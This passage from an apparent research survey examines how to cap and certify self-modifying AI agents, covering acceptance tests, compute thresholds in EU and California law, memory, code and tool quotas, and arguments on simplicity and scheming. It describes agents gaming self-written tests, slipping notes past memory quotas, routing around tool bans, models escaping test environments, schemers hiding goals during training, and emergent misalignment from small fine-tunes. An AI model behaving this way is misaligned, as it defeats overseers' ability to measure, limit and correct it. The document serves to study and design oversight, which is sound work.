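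In another setup, no large gain was available and the models answered with some randomness. The greedy rule made between 13 and 21 changes per run, most of them false, and the smallest model lost 4.9 points. The *PACE* rule made less than one change per run. These error rates are rough because they come from an audit on 120 new problems, which may be too few to show a small real gain.

Because the *PACE* rule is strict, it misses some gains. With a milder harmful sentence, it captured an average of 14 of the roughly 18 points available, while the greedy rule captured all 18. The 5% limit also applies only to a candidate that doesn't depend on the test problems, and a candidate shaped by earlier results does depend on them. The paper treats this problem as an empirical matter. In the forest experiment, a simpler rule with the same 5% limit for each candidate made only a few false acceptances.

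Wu and colleagues' method draws new test cases for every candidate. In their largest experiment, an image classifier could continue training at one of three speeds. On its test draws, the first selected candidate corrected 3,941 of the current version's errors and made 954 new ones. The system adopted the candidate, and accuracy on a separate set of images rose from 65.4% to 77.4%.

The next candidate looked 0.43 points better on the development data. On 25,000 new test draws it won 401 times and lost 405 times, so the system kept the current version. The experiment shows that the procedure works from start to finish, but two decisions are too few to estimate an error rate. Wu and colleagues no longer count their earlier version's gains on an image benchmark and a moon-landing game as certified improvements.

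The draws came from a fixed pool of 49,968 images, and the same image could appear in both tests. The certificate therefore applies only to accuracy on that pool. An overseer with a limited supply of data can use this method indefinitely, but a learner could still specialize to the pool.

Their simulations also show that reducing false acceptances does not always reduce damage. Between 0.15% and 0.20% of runs contained a false acceptance under the stricter rule, which set one error budget for the whole run, compared with 3.4% to 4.0% when each decision had its own 5% limit. But almost all the false acceptances that the stricter rule avoided were of changes that had no effect. The stricter rule also rejected more of the useful changes and ended with lower performance in all four settings.

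Cai and colleagues analyze why an agent might stop improving under their own "Two-Gate" rule, which limits changes in performance, not capacity. The test may be rejecting good edits, or the agent may no longer be proposing any. If each of N independent proposals has a probability P of being good enough, the chance that at least one is good enough is 1 − (1 − P)^N. For P = 2% and N = 50, this is 64%. If P has fallen to 0.1%, it is only 5%, so a better test would hardly help.

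None of these methods limits the learner's capacity.

| Method | False acceptances limited for | Largest test |
|---|---|---|
| REUSE (Sun and colleagues) | The whole run | 200 rounds of edits to a small prediction program |
| Wu and colleagues | The whole run | Two candidate versions of an image classifier |
| *PACE* | Each decision | Edits to the instructions of models with up to 3 billion parameters |
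| *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* | The whole run, by design | A coding agent, without the gate on edits to its own program |

The last entry, *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, comes closest to a realistic self-editing agent. It describes a system that repairs software and can change its own instructions, tools and memory. But the gate for these changes took too long to run, so it was left out of the live experiments.

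### Tests that the agent writes itself

All these acceptance tests assume that someone other than the learner supplies the test cases. An agent working on new problems may have none, so an obvious solution is for it to write its own. In July 2026, Guo and colleagues reported in *Self-authored verification is unreliable in heuristic self-improving agents* that agents which write their own tests improve the tests more than the policy, which decides how they act. A rising score on such tests is therefore weak evidence of progress.

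More test data would not solve this, because statistical methods correct only for chance. If an agent writes 10,000 easy cases, it can measure its success on easy cases very precisely and still learn little about hard ones.

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* includes a partial safeguard. The agent writes tests from the description of a software fault, and the system keeps only those that fail on the unrepaired program, which removes tests that any program would pass. The official tests measure the final result and never guide the search. The safeguard can still let through a test that fails for the wrong reason. For instance, a test might check for a new file instead of checking whether the fault is gone, and the agent could then pass it by creating the file.

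### Caps on large self-editing agents

No published experiment appears to have compared a large self-editing agent with and without a capacity cap. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* comes closest. One of its components uses description length to control how the agent's code library grows, which acts more like a complexity penalty than a fixed cap. On 52 software-repair tasks, the full set of mechanisms raised the number solved from 24 to 28 with one language model and from 29 to 34 with another. Each figure comes from a single run, and the results don't isolate the description-length component's contribution.

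A direct comparison would be fairly easy to set up for a coding agent whose language model stays fixed. The overseer could cap the agent's capacity by limiting how many bits of each version's program differ from the original and by blocking other places to store information. Researchers could run the Darwin Gödel Machine under several such limits, with the same tasks and budget, and then test the final versions on tasks not used in the search.

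## Compute, memory and tools as limits that can be enforced

Outsiders can rarely inspect a company's network weights, but they can often measure the resources used to build and run a system. Lawmakers have mostly relied on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For an agent that rewrites its own code while its weights stay fixed, an overseer would have to measure other things, such as memory, tools, code and computation per task.

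### What training compute measures

When a language model reads a token, each parameter takes part in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Training adds about four more to work out how the parameter should change. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND operations. For 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this is about 9 × 10²⁴ operations.

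Someone who knows neither number can estimate the total operations by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the chip's peak speed and the share of that speed the developer achieves. An H100, a common AI chip made by Nvidia, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At 40% of peak speed, 30,000 H100s take about 96 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. The same chip is about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so a developer who switched to 8 bits could reach the same count in about 48 days with the same chips.

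Outside estimates of compute can be quite inaccurate. In a reply on the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the commenter Vladimir Nesov cut an earlier guess about one family of Anthropic models from 50,000 H100s' worth of compute to 25,000 after the company disclosed more about its training.

A limit on training compute only indirectly limits what a model can express. Training the same network for twice as long doubles the compute without changing the hypothesis class, while an untrained network with a trillion parameters has an enormous class and has used no training compute. At a typical ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, 10²⁶ operations are enough to train a network of about 900 billion parameters, far too many for a useful uniform guarantee. A limit on training compute can therefore serve only to limit what a system can do.

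### The thresholds in law

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The model's provider must then evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, unless the provider persuades the European Commission that the model does not carry systemic risk.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, sets its training compute threshold at 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications", according to the definition quoted by the California Department of Technology. According to the National Law Review, developers above the threshold must publish a transparency report by the time they deploy a new frontier model, and those with more than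 $500 million in yearly revenue have the heaviest duties. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks, according to the Carnegie Endowment's report *Trust but Verify* (2026).

Neither law sets a cap, so a developer may train a model of any size as long as it carries out the duties that come with it. In November 2026 the Governor of California's office recommended that the state have the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The announcement doesn't specify what unit such a cap would use.

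### A rule on the size of a modification

In July 2025 the European Commission issued guidelines on when someone who modifies another company's general-purpose model becomes a provider with their own legal duties. The indicative criterion for becoming a provider is that the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. A modifier who can't find out how much compute the original model used may compare against a third of the relevant legal threshold instead.

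This is already a rule about how much a model may change before someone has to answer for it, so it is a useful precedent for self-modifying learners. But it compares one modification with one original model, and an agent might retrain itself every night. Suppose the original took 3 × 10²⁵ operations and each night's training takes 10²³. The result depends on how the overseer counts:

- If each night counts separately, the agent never comes near the limit of 10²⁵.
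- If the nights add up and the original stays fixed, the agent passes the limit on the 101st night.
- If the latest version counts as the new original, each modification can use almost a third of all the compute spent so far. Ten such modifications multiply the total by nearly 18, and none of them passes the limit.

The whole series is limited only if a running total is measured from a fixed starting point. SB 53 requires such a total, since its definition of a frontier model adds the compute used in later modifications to that of the original run. Under this definition, a model first trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and then given another 10²⁴ every month becomes a frontier model in the eleventh month. The Commission's guidelines also treat everything the original provider does after the main training run starts as part of the same model. The gap therefore mainly affects agents operated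 by someone other than the original provider.

Compute is also a poor measure of how much a modification changes a system. Fan and colleagues' model edited its own weights without a training run. Suppose it had originally trained on 15 trillion tokens and used 100,000 tokens of reasoning for each edit. Generating a token takes about a third as much compute as training on one, so even if the reasoning counted as training compute, the model could make about 150 million edits before using a third of the original compute. An agent that deletes a line from its own instructions uses no training compute, however much the deletion changes its behavior.

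### How a fixed threshold erodes

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier, fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, so efficiency doubled every 16 months.

Recent estimates are much higher. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark is an S-shaped function of the model's capability minus the benchmark's difficulty. On this scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. According to Epoch AI, the research organization where several of them work, combining this trend with data on training compute shows how much of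 the improvement came from better software.

Suppose ten times as much compute adds 0.4 units, and developers use four times as much compute each year. The extra compute accounts for 0.24 of the 0.55 units. Software accounts for the other 0.31, and matching that with compute alone would take about six times as much compute. Ho and colleagues' actual estimate of the yearly efficiency gain is also about sixfold.

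A threshold meant to stand for a fixed level of capability has to fall at the same rate. The costs below assume H100s running at 40% of peak speed and rented at $2 per chip-hour.

| Years after the threshold was set | Equivalent threshold, sixfold gains a year | Cost of such a training run | Equivalent threshold, efficiency doubling every 16 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | $139 million | 10²⁶ |
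| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | $23 million | 5.9 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | $3.9 million | 3.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | $0.6 million | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

At the faster rate, California's threshold would have to drop below the EU's within two years to keep covering equally capable models. If it stayed at 10²⁶ operations, developers could by then train models that would have needed 3.6 × 10²⁷ operations when it was set, without crossing it. The exact rate is uncertain, partly because Ho and colleagues reduce capability to one number, and efficiency may improve faster for some abilities than for others.

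There is already evidence that the compute threshold no longer covers some of the most capable models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published in December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. The forum user backslashN adds that, according to a later clarification, this figure includes reinforcement learning. Under SB 53, a developer that has trained one model above the threshold stays covered, but the duty to publish a report before deployment applies to frontier models, which the law defines by that threshold, so a model can be among the best in the world and fall outside the duty.

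Nesov thinks Anthropic's strongest models probably passed 10²⁶ operations. BackslashN considers the disclosure bad news for international agreements that would rely on monitoring large computing clusters, because dangerous models might soon need less compute than monitors would notice. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities require. If a model needed 3 × 10²⁶ operations and new methods are three times as efficient, matching it still takes 10²⁶. Both positions are informed guesses, but even on Nesov's figures, another year of sixfold efficiency gains would cut the requirement to 1.7 × 10²⁵.

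Lowering the threshold brings in more developers. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that a proposed federal threshold of 10²⁵ would burden smaller companies, since leading models use about 10²⁷. As hardware gets cheaper, more models also pass a fixed threshold, which the law firm Orrick calls scope creep in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). So a fixed threshold gradually covers more developers who are far from the frontier and misses more models that are close to it.

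SB 53 deals with this by requiring the Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions. The first recommendation is due by January 1, 2027, and the State of California's list of agency reports shows none filed so far. The legislature would have to make any changes the department recommends. With sixfold gains a year, even a threshold that legislators corrected every January would be six times too high by December.

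### Thresholds as a first filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the main case for compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). A developer knows roughly how much compute a run will take before it starts, outsiders can check the figure against chips and electricity, and staying under a threshold usually means building a weaker model. Heim and Koessler recommend using a threshold to choose which models to examine more closely, and other evidence to decide what precautions a model needs. SB 53 similarly requires the department to prefer definitions that developers can apply in advance and outsiders can verify.

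Sara Hooker, in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), objected that the relation between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast for a fixed threshold. Small recent models often outperform much larger old ones, and training compute doesn't account for techniques that developers apply after training. Hooker suggested combining other measures of risk with thresholds that are updated as the field changes, such as a percentile of the models released each year. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises the narrow scope of SB 53 but similarly criticizes its static threshold. It probably understates the problem, because it cites the 16-month doubling time.

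A moving percentile would identify the largest models of each year, but it wouldn't hold capability fixed, because the models in the top tenth keep getting better. An overseer could use it to decide which companies to examine, but not to keep every system below some level of ability.

The objections weaken the case for a cap much more than the case for a filter. If a filter misses a model, a closer look is delayed, but an overseer can use a second criterion, such as benchmark scores, to catch the model. If a cap misses a model, there may be no other protection.

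A limit on the compute per model also leaves a company's total compute unlimited. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's bill for computing power and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. At the rental price assumed above, a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about 1.4% of that. The rest can pay for experiments, serving customers, and agents that work on the next model.

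### Capping one quantity moves the effort elsewhere

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. A company would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Such a limit would weaken more slowly than a limit on compute, because the loss already reflects improvements in pretraining methods.

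Kaplan welcomed the proposal but pointed out that this measure doesn't capture reinforcement learning. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* gives his examples. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. The companies measure loss on different data, and the index scores come from different test settings, so small differences mean little. But a ten-point gain at nearly constant loss is hard to attribute to these inconsistencies.

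Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining alone could lead developers to do more reinforcement learning, which has risks of its own. Anthropic would rather test what the final models can do and whether they can evade monitoring, and measure how much AI contributes to building new systems.

A system can also improve without any change to its weights. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Tom Davidson and colleagues estimated how much extra training compute would bring the same gains as better prompts, tools and surrounding software. Most of the techniques they surveyed matched more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some matched more than a twentyfold increase. None of the Darwin Gödel Machine's progress would have counted against a limit on training compute, because its language model's weights never changed.

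### Memory

Persistent memory is whatever an agent can write during one task and read during another. The storage operator can measure it in bytes and enforce a quota, as on any shared computer system. An agent with 64 kilobytes of notes has 512,000 changeable bits, which is an upper bound on what the notes add to its capacity.

Many agents also search a document store. The overseer should meter what the agent writes or selects there, rather than the store's total size. A library fixed before the test exists adds no capacity, however large it is, if the agent can't change it. If the agent may select 100 documents to search from a fixed library of a million, its selection takes about 1,470 bits to record. If it may write 100 documents of 2,000 characters each, they take up to 1.6 million bits. This count doesn't work for live web search, because pages can change after the test comes out and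 may contain its answers.

A memory cap forces an agent to forget things by dropping or condensing old notes. Condensing is dangerous too, since this is how the OpenClaw agent lost its instruction to ask before acting. A safer design would keep standing instructions in a separate file that the agent can't edit and that doesn't count towards the cap.

An agent that runs out of memory may leave notes in file names, code comments, calendar entries or messages to another agent, often without intending to evade the limit. It may also get outside the metered system. The Governor of California's office refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. A memory quota is reliable only if the overseer also controls network access.

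### Code

Version-control software already records every change to a program, so anyone with a copy of the repository can measure how much the current version differs from the first. The overseer can compress the difference with a compressor chosen in advance and count the bits.

Outside packages complicate the count because one line can import a large library. If the overseer freezes a registry of a million packages before the test exists, choosing one takes about 20 bits, however much code that package contains. With a live registry, the agent could publish its own package and import it, so a few characters would stand for any amount of new code.

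A cap on code length rewards terse programs, which are hard to read, and this makes it harder for people to check the agent's edits. Excluding comments from the count would remove that pressure, but the agent could then use comments as memory that doesn't count toward the cap. One solution is to show comments to human reviewers and strip them from the copy that the agent reads.

### Tools

The number of tools is easy to count, though it is a poor measure of what a learner can do with them. A learner with 20 fixed tools can form about 10¹³ ten-step recipes, and recording one takes about 43 bits. But a single tool that runs arbitrary code can do everything those 20 can, and much more.

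A code runner adds almost nothing to the count used to judge whether test results can be trusted, because any program the agent wants to keep has to go into its code or notes, where the overseer counts it anyway. But it may matter more than everything else combined when the aim is to limit what the agent can do. Permissions are therefore a better basis for limits than the number of tools. The operator can list which files a tool can write to, which addresses it can reach, how much money it can spend and whether it can start other agents.

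Such limits make some tasks impossible. An agent without network access can't install a missing package or read current documentation. An agent may also get around a ban on one tool by using another. For instance, it could put a command into a build script that the permitted test tool then runs.

### Computation per task

Companies that run models can count the tokens and chip time used by each request, and most already do so for billing. Outsiders have to rely on those figures unless they have access to the companies' systems. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic published a snapshot of how it allocates compute, how much of its AI research is done by AI, and how well it oversees its agents' actions. It also plans to give independent evaluators access to the systems and data behind such figures.

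A cap on computation limits what each program can do in a single run, but it doesn't reduce the number of programs an agent could store. It hurts performance mainly on hard problems, where long reasoning helps most.

An agent can get around a limit on computation by starting helpers that each have their own budget, or by sending the work to another company's model. It can also work out answers between tasks and store them. Suppose a type of yes/no question has 2²⁰ possible versions, each of which takes an hour to answer. A table of all the answers takes up 131 kilobytes, and looking one up takes almost no time. A tight limit on computation is therefore weak if the agent has plenty of memory, and an agent with little memory but plenty of computation can work out each answer again. The overseer has to set the two limits together and count what helpers use toward the limits of the agent that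 started them.

### A budget for one coding agent

A hypothetical software-repair agent uses a language model with 100 billion fixed parameters and may rewrite the program around the model. An overseer has 10,000 pass-or-fail repair tasks and wants to reuse them for 50 rounds of self-editing, with one candidate per round. The agent has no write access to the quotas or the code that enforces them. One possible budget is as follows.

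| Resource | Limit | Who can meter it | Persistent bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to the program | 16 kB, compressed | Anyone with the repository | 128,000 |
| Notes | 64 kB | Storage operator | 512,000 |
| Documents | 100 from a frozen library of a million | Storage operator | 1,470 |
| Packages | 10 from a frozen registry of a million | Anyone with the repository | under 200 |
| Tools | 20 fixed tools, which the agent can switch on or off, with no network access | Operator of the agent | 20 |
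| Computation | 200,000 tokens per task, including helpers | Company that runs the model | 0 |

The persistent bits total about 642,000. If the overseer knew only that, the description-length bound would require about 22 million tasks to keep the true failure rate within 10 percentage points of the measured one. To get the same assurance from 10,000 tasks, the overseer would have to cut the total to 284 bits, or about 35 characters of text, which is too little for any useful agent to work with.

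The final version can't contain more information about the 10,000 tasks than the agent can store, or more than it has found out about them. Limiting what the agent finds out is much less burdensome. Suppose the overseer reports only whether each candidate was accepted, as in Sun and colleagues' method, and wipes everything the agent wrote while working on those tasks. After 50 rounds there are 2⁵⁰ possible sequences of verdicts, so the final version takes at most 50 bits to identify, given everything fixed beforehand. With 95% confidence, its true failure rate is then at most 4.3 points above the measured rate. If the overseer reported exact scores instead, the record could take 664 bits, and the bound would rise to about 15 points.

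The limits on code and notes therefore do not contribute to this guarantee, but they may help with correction. Sixteen kilobytes of compressed changes might correspond to 1,500 lines of source code, which a reviewer could read in a day or two. If the changes were ten times as large, the overseer would probably have to rely on another program to read them.

The limit on computation keeps the whole search affordable. Running fifty candidates on 10,000 tasks uses at most 100 billion tokens, which would cost $100,000 at an assumed price of $1 per million. The search takes about 2 × 10²² operations, one five-thousandth of California's threshold. Since the agent never changes its weights, none of this computation would count as training.

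The 64-kilobyte memory budget is harder to enforce once the agent works for real users. During testing, the overseer can start every task from a clean copy of the repository. A user's repository has to persist, so the agent can leave information in one repair and read it during the next. If the overseer counts these repairs as memory, ordinary work soon uses up the budget, but if it doesn't, the agent has unmetered memory.

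## Whether simpler learners are safer learners

A complexity budget like this can keep an agent's measured success rate on software repairs close to the true one. It can't show whether the agent lied to a user about a repair or deleted files it should have kept. The theorems would cover such conduct only if the tests measured it. Without such tests, the claim that simpler learners behave better needs some other justification.

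### Counting harm as test error

The forum post *Structural Risk Minimization* applies the classical theory directly to conduct. People write moral problems, each with two possible actions, and mark the right action. The system then chooses a policy, a rule that picks an action in every situation. Each wrong choice counts as one error, so every policy has an empirical risk based on its errors on the marked problems and a true risk based on its expected errors on new ones.

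The description-length bound applies if the system chooses from a list of policies that was fixed in advance. With a shorter list, it takes fewer bits to pick out one policy, so the bound on wrong choices in new cases is tighter.

The argument for limiting complexity is that people can rarely write down exactly what they want, so a system that searches hard enough for a policy with a high score on an imperfect measure will probably find one that exploits the imperfections, much as a learner overfits. The proposed remedy is structural risk minimization over programs, which lets the system search further only if people have marked more problems.

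This is the best argument for simplicity as a safety measure, because the bound covers conduct itself and doesn't assume that good policies are short. But the argument needs a reliable measure of moral error. Suppose the labelers mistakenly approve of a kind of flattery that comes up in 5% of cases. A policy that matches every label then has no measured errors but is wrong 5% of the time, and more labels from the same people won't reveal those errors.

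The measure also counts a tactless remark and a fatal overdose as one error each. If a policy of up to 100 bits makes no errors on about 72,000 problems, a sharper form of the bound puts its true risk below one in a thousand. A system that makes a million choices could still get about a thousand wrong, and all of those errors could be serious without violating the bound.

The marked problems also have to resemble the ones the system will face. The post concedes that this assumption "does not really make sense". A system's actions change its situation, and the choices that matter most, such as whether to resist a shutdown, might never come up in the test. The set-up also doesn't let the system learn after it has picked its policy. One reader suggested using a statistical test to compare new problems with the old ones, and asking people for labels when the two differ. This might catch a general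 drift, but probably not a single unusual case.

### Short rules with the wrong aim

The bound treats all policies of the same length alike, but if training favours short policies, it matters which policies are short. Hubinger and colleagues argue in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) that pressure for short descriptions favours systems that search for ways to reach an objective over systems that have memorized what to do.

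One of their examples is a maze. Suppose it has 10,000 two-way junctions on the route to the exit. Recording that route takes 10,000 bits, while a program that searches any maze for the exit might need 200 characters, or 1,600 bits. A cap of 5,000 bits would rule out the memorized route but allow the search program, which can also solve new mazes.

Variety has a similar effect. In their simplified model, training has a total effort P, measured in bits, and faces N kinds of task that each need a different approach. Building x bits of search power into the system uses up f(x) of the effort. Training divides the rest among the tasks as fixed habits, so the amount available for each task is

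(P − f(x)) / N + x.

If each bit of search power takes 20 bits of effort, search becomes worthwhile once there are more than 20 kinds of task. An open-ended learner that keeps producing new kinds of task would eventually pass any such threshold.

Search becomes dangerous when the objective is wrong. In another example from Hubinger and colleagues, the designer rewards an agent for reaching a door, and every door in the training mazes is red. An agent that looks for red things does just as well in training but goes to the wrong place once the doors are blue. Since more wrong objectives than right ones fit the training data, Hubinger and colleagues expect that several wrong ones will usually be simpler than any right one. A preference for short descriptions would then favour a wrong objective.

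Hubinger and colleagues call large capacity potentially "both a blessing and a curse". A system with very little capacity may have no room for a search procedure, but a system that can't represent the designer's objective exactly can learn only an approximation of it. A limit on running time discourages search, which takes time. But any search that does develop is more likely to optimize for a convenient substitute for the real objective, because working out the real one takes longer. If an overseer limits both code length and computation per task, the first limit could encourage search while the second discourages it. These are theoretical hypotheses, presented without experiments.

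### Simplicity and scheming

A system with a wrong objective might also hide it during training. Hubinger and colleagues think the system would need an objective that extends beyond the current round of training, some understanding that it will be modified if it performs poorly, and an expectation that the threat of modification will eventually end. A system too limited to understand its own training could not hide its objective in this way. This is a reason to limit a system's ability, but a cap on VC dimension does not limit ability.

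*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines an argument that if training favours simple systems, it may also favour schemers, meaning systems that play along with training in order to gain power later. Almost any long-term goal can give a system a reason to scheme, so training can produce a schemer with whichever of these goals is simplest. A system that behaves well because it wants to be helpful needs that particular goal, even if a simpler one exists.

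Carlsmith estimates that a schemer with a simpler goal would save only a tiny share of a large model's parameters. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, uses at most 1% of them to represent concepts as complex as honesty, and knows at least 10,000 such concepts. Each concept then takes at most about a million parameters on average, so a schemer whose goal took only one parameter would save at most a millionth of the model's capacity.

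Even this estimate is too high, because a schemer also has to understand honesty in order to fake it. Its simpler goal saves only the difference between the bits needed to point to one stored concept and the bits needed to point to another. In Carlsmith's illustration, a simple concept might sit at location 15 in an internal database and a complex one at location 125,355. Writing those numbers takes 4 and 17 bits, so the simpler goal saves 13 bits. But a schemer may need extra parameters to work out when to behave well and when to stop.

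Carlsmith thinks the most convincing reason to expect training to favour simplicity is that simple methods free up parameters for other uses. A complexity cap that made parameters scarce would strengthen this pressure, but it would still be weak if the simpler method saved only a few bits.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject the argument altogether. They mainly dispute a related claim, that training will probably produce schemers because there are more possible schemers than non-schemers. By the same reasoning, they reply, large networks would always overfit. In one experiment they cite, a network learned four-digit addition from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. Almost every function that fits those 992 answers is wrong nearly everywhere else, yet such networks do generalize.

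They also cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to fit their training data and fail on everything else. These networks did no better than chance on new cases, though their parameters were often close to those of a normally trained network with 98.5% test accuracy. So networks can learn rules that fit the training data but fail on new cases, as the random-label experiments also showed, and ordinary training avoids those rules.

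Belrose and Pope construct a similar parody of the simplicity argument. In the parody, training should prefer overfitting because giving the same answer to every problem outside the training set is simpler than adding correctly. But a network that did this would also have to store its training answers as exceptions. Storing 992 sums takes about 14,000 bits, far more than a program for addition needs. A schemer has no such list to store, so the parody doesn't refute the original argument.

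Good generalization is also weak evidence against scheming, because a schemer would do well on any case that it took for a test. Evidence about which kinds of rules training tends to produce is more relevant. Belrose and Pope point out that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes a little, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour drastically when it noticed subtle signs that it could escape. They add that deep networks work like collections of shallower ones, which would make long chains of strategic reasoning hard to implement. That argument is weaker for models that write out their reasoning step by step. Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

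One reader objected that almost any goal is compatible with good training performance once a system is able to scheme, so the success of networks that can't scheme proves little. Another described an experiment by Langosco and colleagues (2023) in which an agent played a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand end. The agent learned to run right instead of collecting the coin. Moving the coin to random places in a couple of percent of the training games was enough to fix this. A cap on capacity would not have provided the more varied data that the agent needed.

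### Small changes with broad effects

Experiments on language models provide more direct evidence on whether limiting the size of a change limits the harm it can do. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained models to write code with hidden security flaws, and the models also began to give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Later that year, Turner and colleagues produced it with a single rank-1 adapter, the smallest kind of low-rank change. For one 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, such an adapter takes up about 131,000 bits at 16 bits per parameter, close to the limit on program changes in the repair agent's budget.

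Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the result by training a 14-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice. After this training, the share of misaligned answers to eight harmless questions, each asked 50 times, rose sharply. About 40 examples of good advice then seemed to cure the model permanently. But the good answers in the training data were much longer than the bad ones, and once the researchers matched the lengths, they could make the model misaligned again. They conclude that the effect is real but brittle, since superficial features of the data can change it.

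In one set of experiments, a smaller adapter did more harm. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained adapters of four sizes for a 32-billion-parameter model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. They then collected 800 answers from each version to questions unrelated to code.

| Adapter rank | Broadly misaligned answers | Insecure code in answers |
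|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 1.4% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 3.2% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 1.4% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 5.4% |

When they trained all the model's parameters on the same data, the rate of broadly misaligned answers was about 0.3%. Their explanation is that a large change to the model has room for a separate skill of writing insecure code, whereas a small one must build on what the model already contains. The easiest way for a small change to fit the data is then to strengthen an existing tendency towards malicious behaviour, which affects everything the model does.

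The evidence for this is limited. Each adapter size had one training run, and the pattern did not appear in models with 7 or 14 billion parameters. The rank-64 adapters also fitted the training data better than the rank-1 adapters, so Drake and Eberstadt attribute the pattern to how far training went, not to rank alone. When the training data was openly harmful medical advice, capacity made little difference, with about 25% of answers misaligned for a rank-32 adapter and 22% for full training. A larger change was therefore safer only when the harm in the training data was hidden.

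Soligo and colleagues (2026) compared the general misaligned solution with a narrow one, in which the model behaves badly only on the training topic. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the general solution was much easier to reach, by measures of efficiency and stability. This fits the idea that training tends to produce short rules, because "give harmful advice" is shorter than "give harmful advice about money and good advice about everything else".

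Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues looked for a way around this by varying how the learning rate rose and fell during training on risky financial advice. They wanted a run that fitted the data at least as well as another but behaved better on other topics. The differences between runs shrank as they tested the models on more questions, and they found none that was clearly better. They acknowledge that all the runs may have ended at the same kind of solution, so a different method might still find a narrow one.

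However, *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) disputes that there is one general solution. The study measured how far each of 822 test prompts was from the training data in the original model's internal representation. The further a prompt was from the training data, the less harmful the answers tended to be (average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data). Rewriting the same content in another format, such as turning medical advice into code, roughly halved the rate of misalignment.

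They also compared the internal directions that separate misaligned from aligned answers in different models. Models trained on medical and financial advice had similar directions, but the direction for insecure code was almost unrelated to the one for medical advice. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on medical advice made the model worse. If Li and colleagues are right, an overseer could partly predict where misconduct will spread by comparing prompts with the training data, but not from the number of bits in the change.

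### Robustness takes room

A cap can also make a learner less safe by leaving it too small to be robust. A classifier is robust if a slight change to its input can't change its answer, and attackers often exploit classifiers that aren't robust. The Lipschitz constant L measures sensitivity to input changes as the most a function's output can change per unit of distance between inputs.

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that fitting data smoothly takes many more parameters than fitting it at all. Suppose there are n examples with noisy labels, each example consists of d numbers, and a model with p parameters fits the data better than the noise should allow. Ignoring constants and logarithms, its sensitivity is then at least

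L ≥ √(nd / p).

With n parameters, about the number needed to fit n points, L is at least √d. Making L a small constant takes about nd parameters, or d times as many.

The proof starts from a single function and labels that are random coin tosses. In many dimensions, a function with low sensitivity has nearly the same value on almost all inputs, provided the input distribution satisfies a property called isoperimetry. Such a function therefore has a tiny chance of matching all n labels, at most about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p noticeably different functions. For one of them to be likely to fit, p has to be at least nd/L², which rearranges to the formula above.

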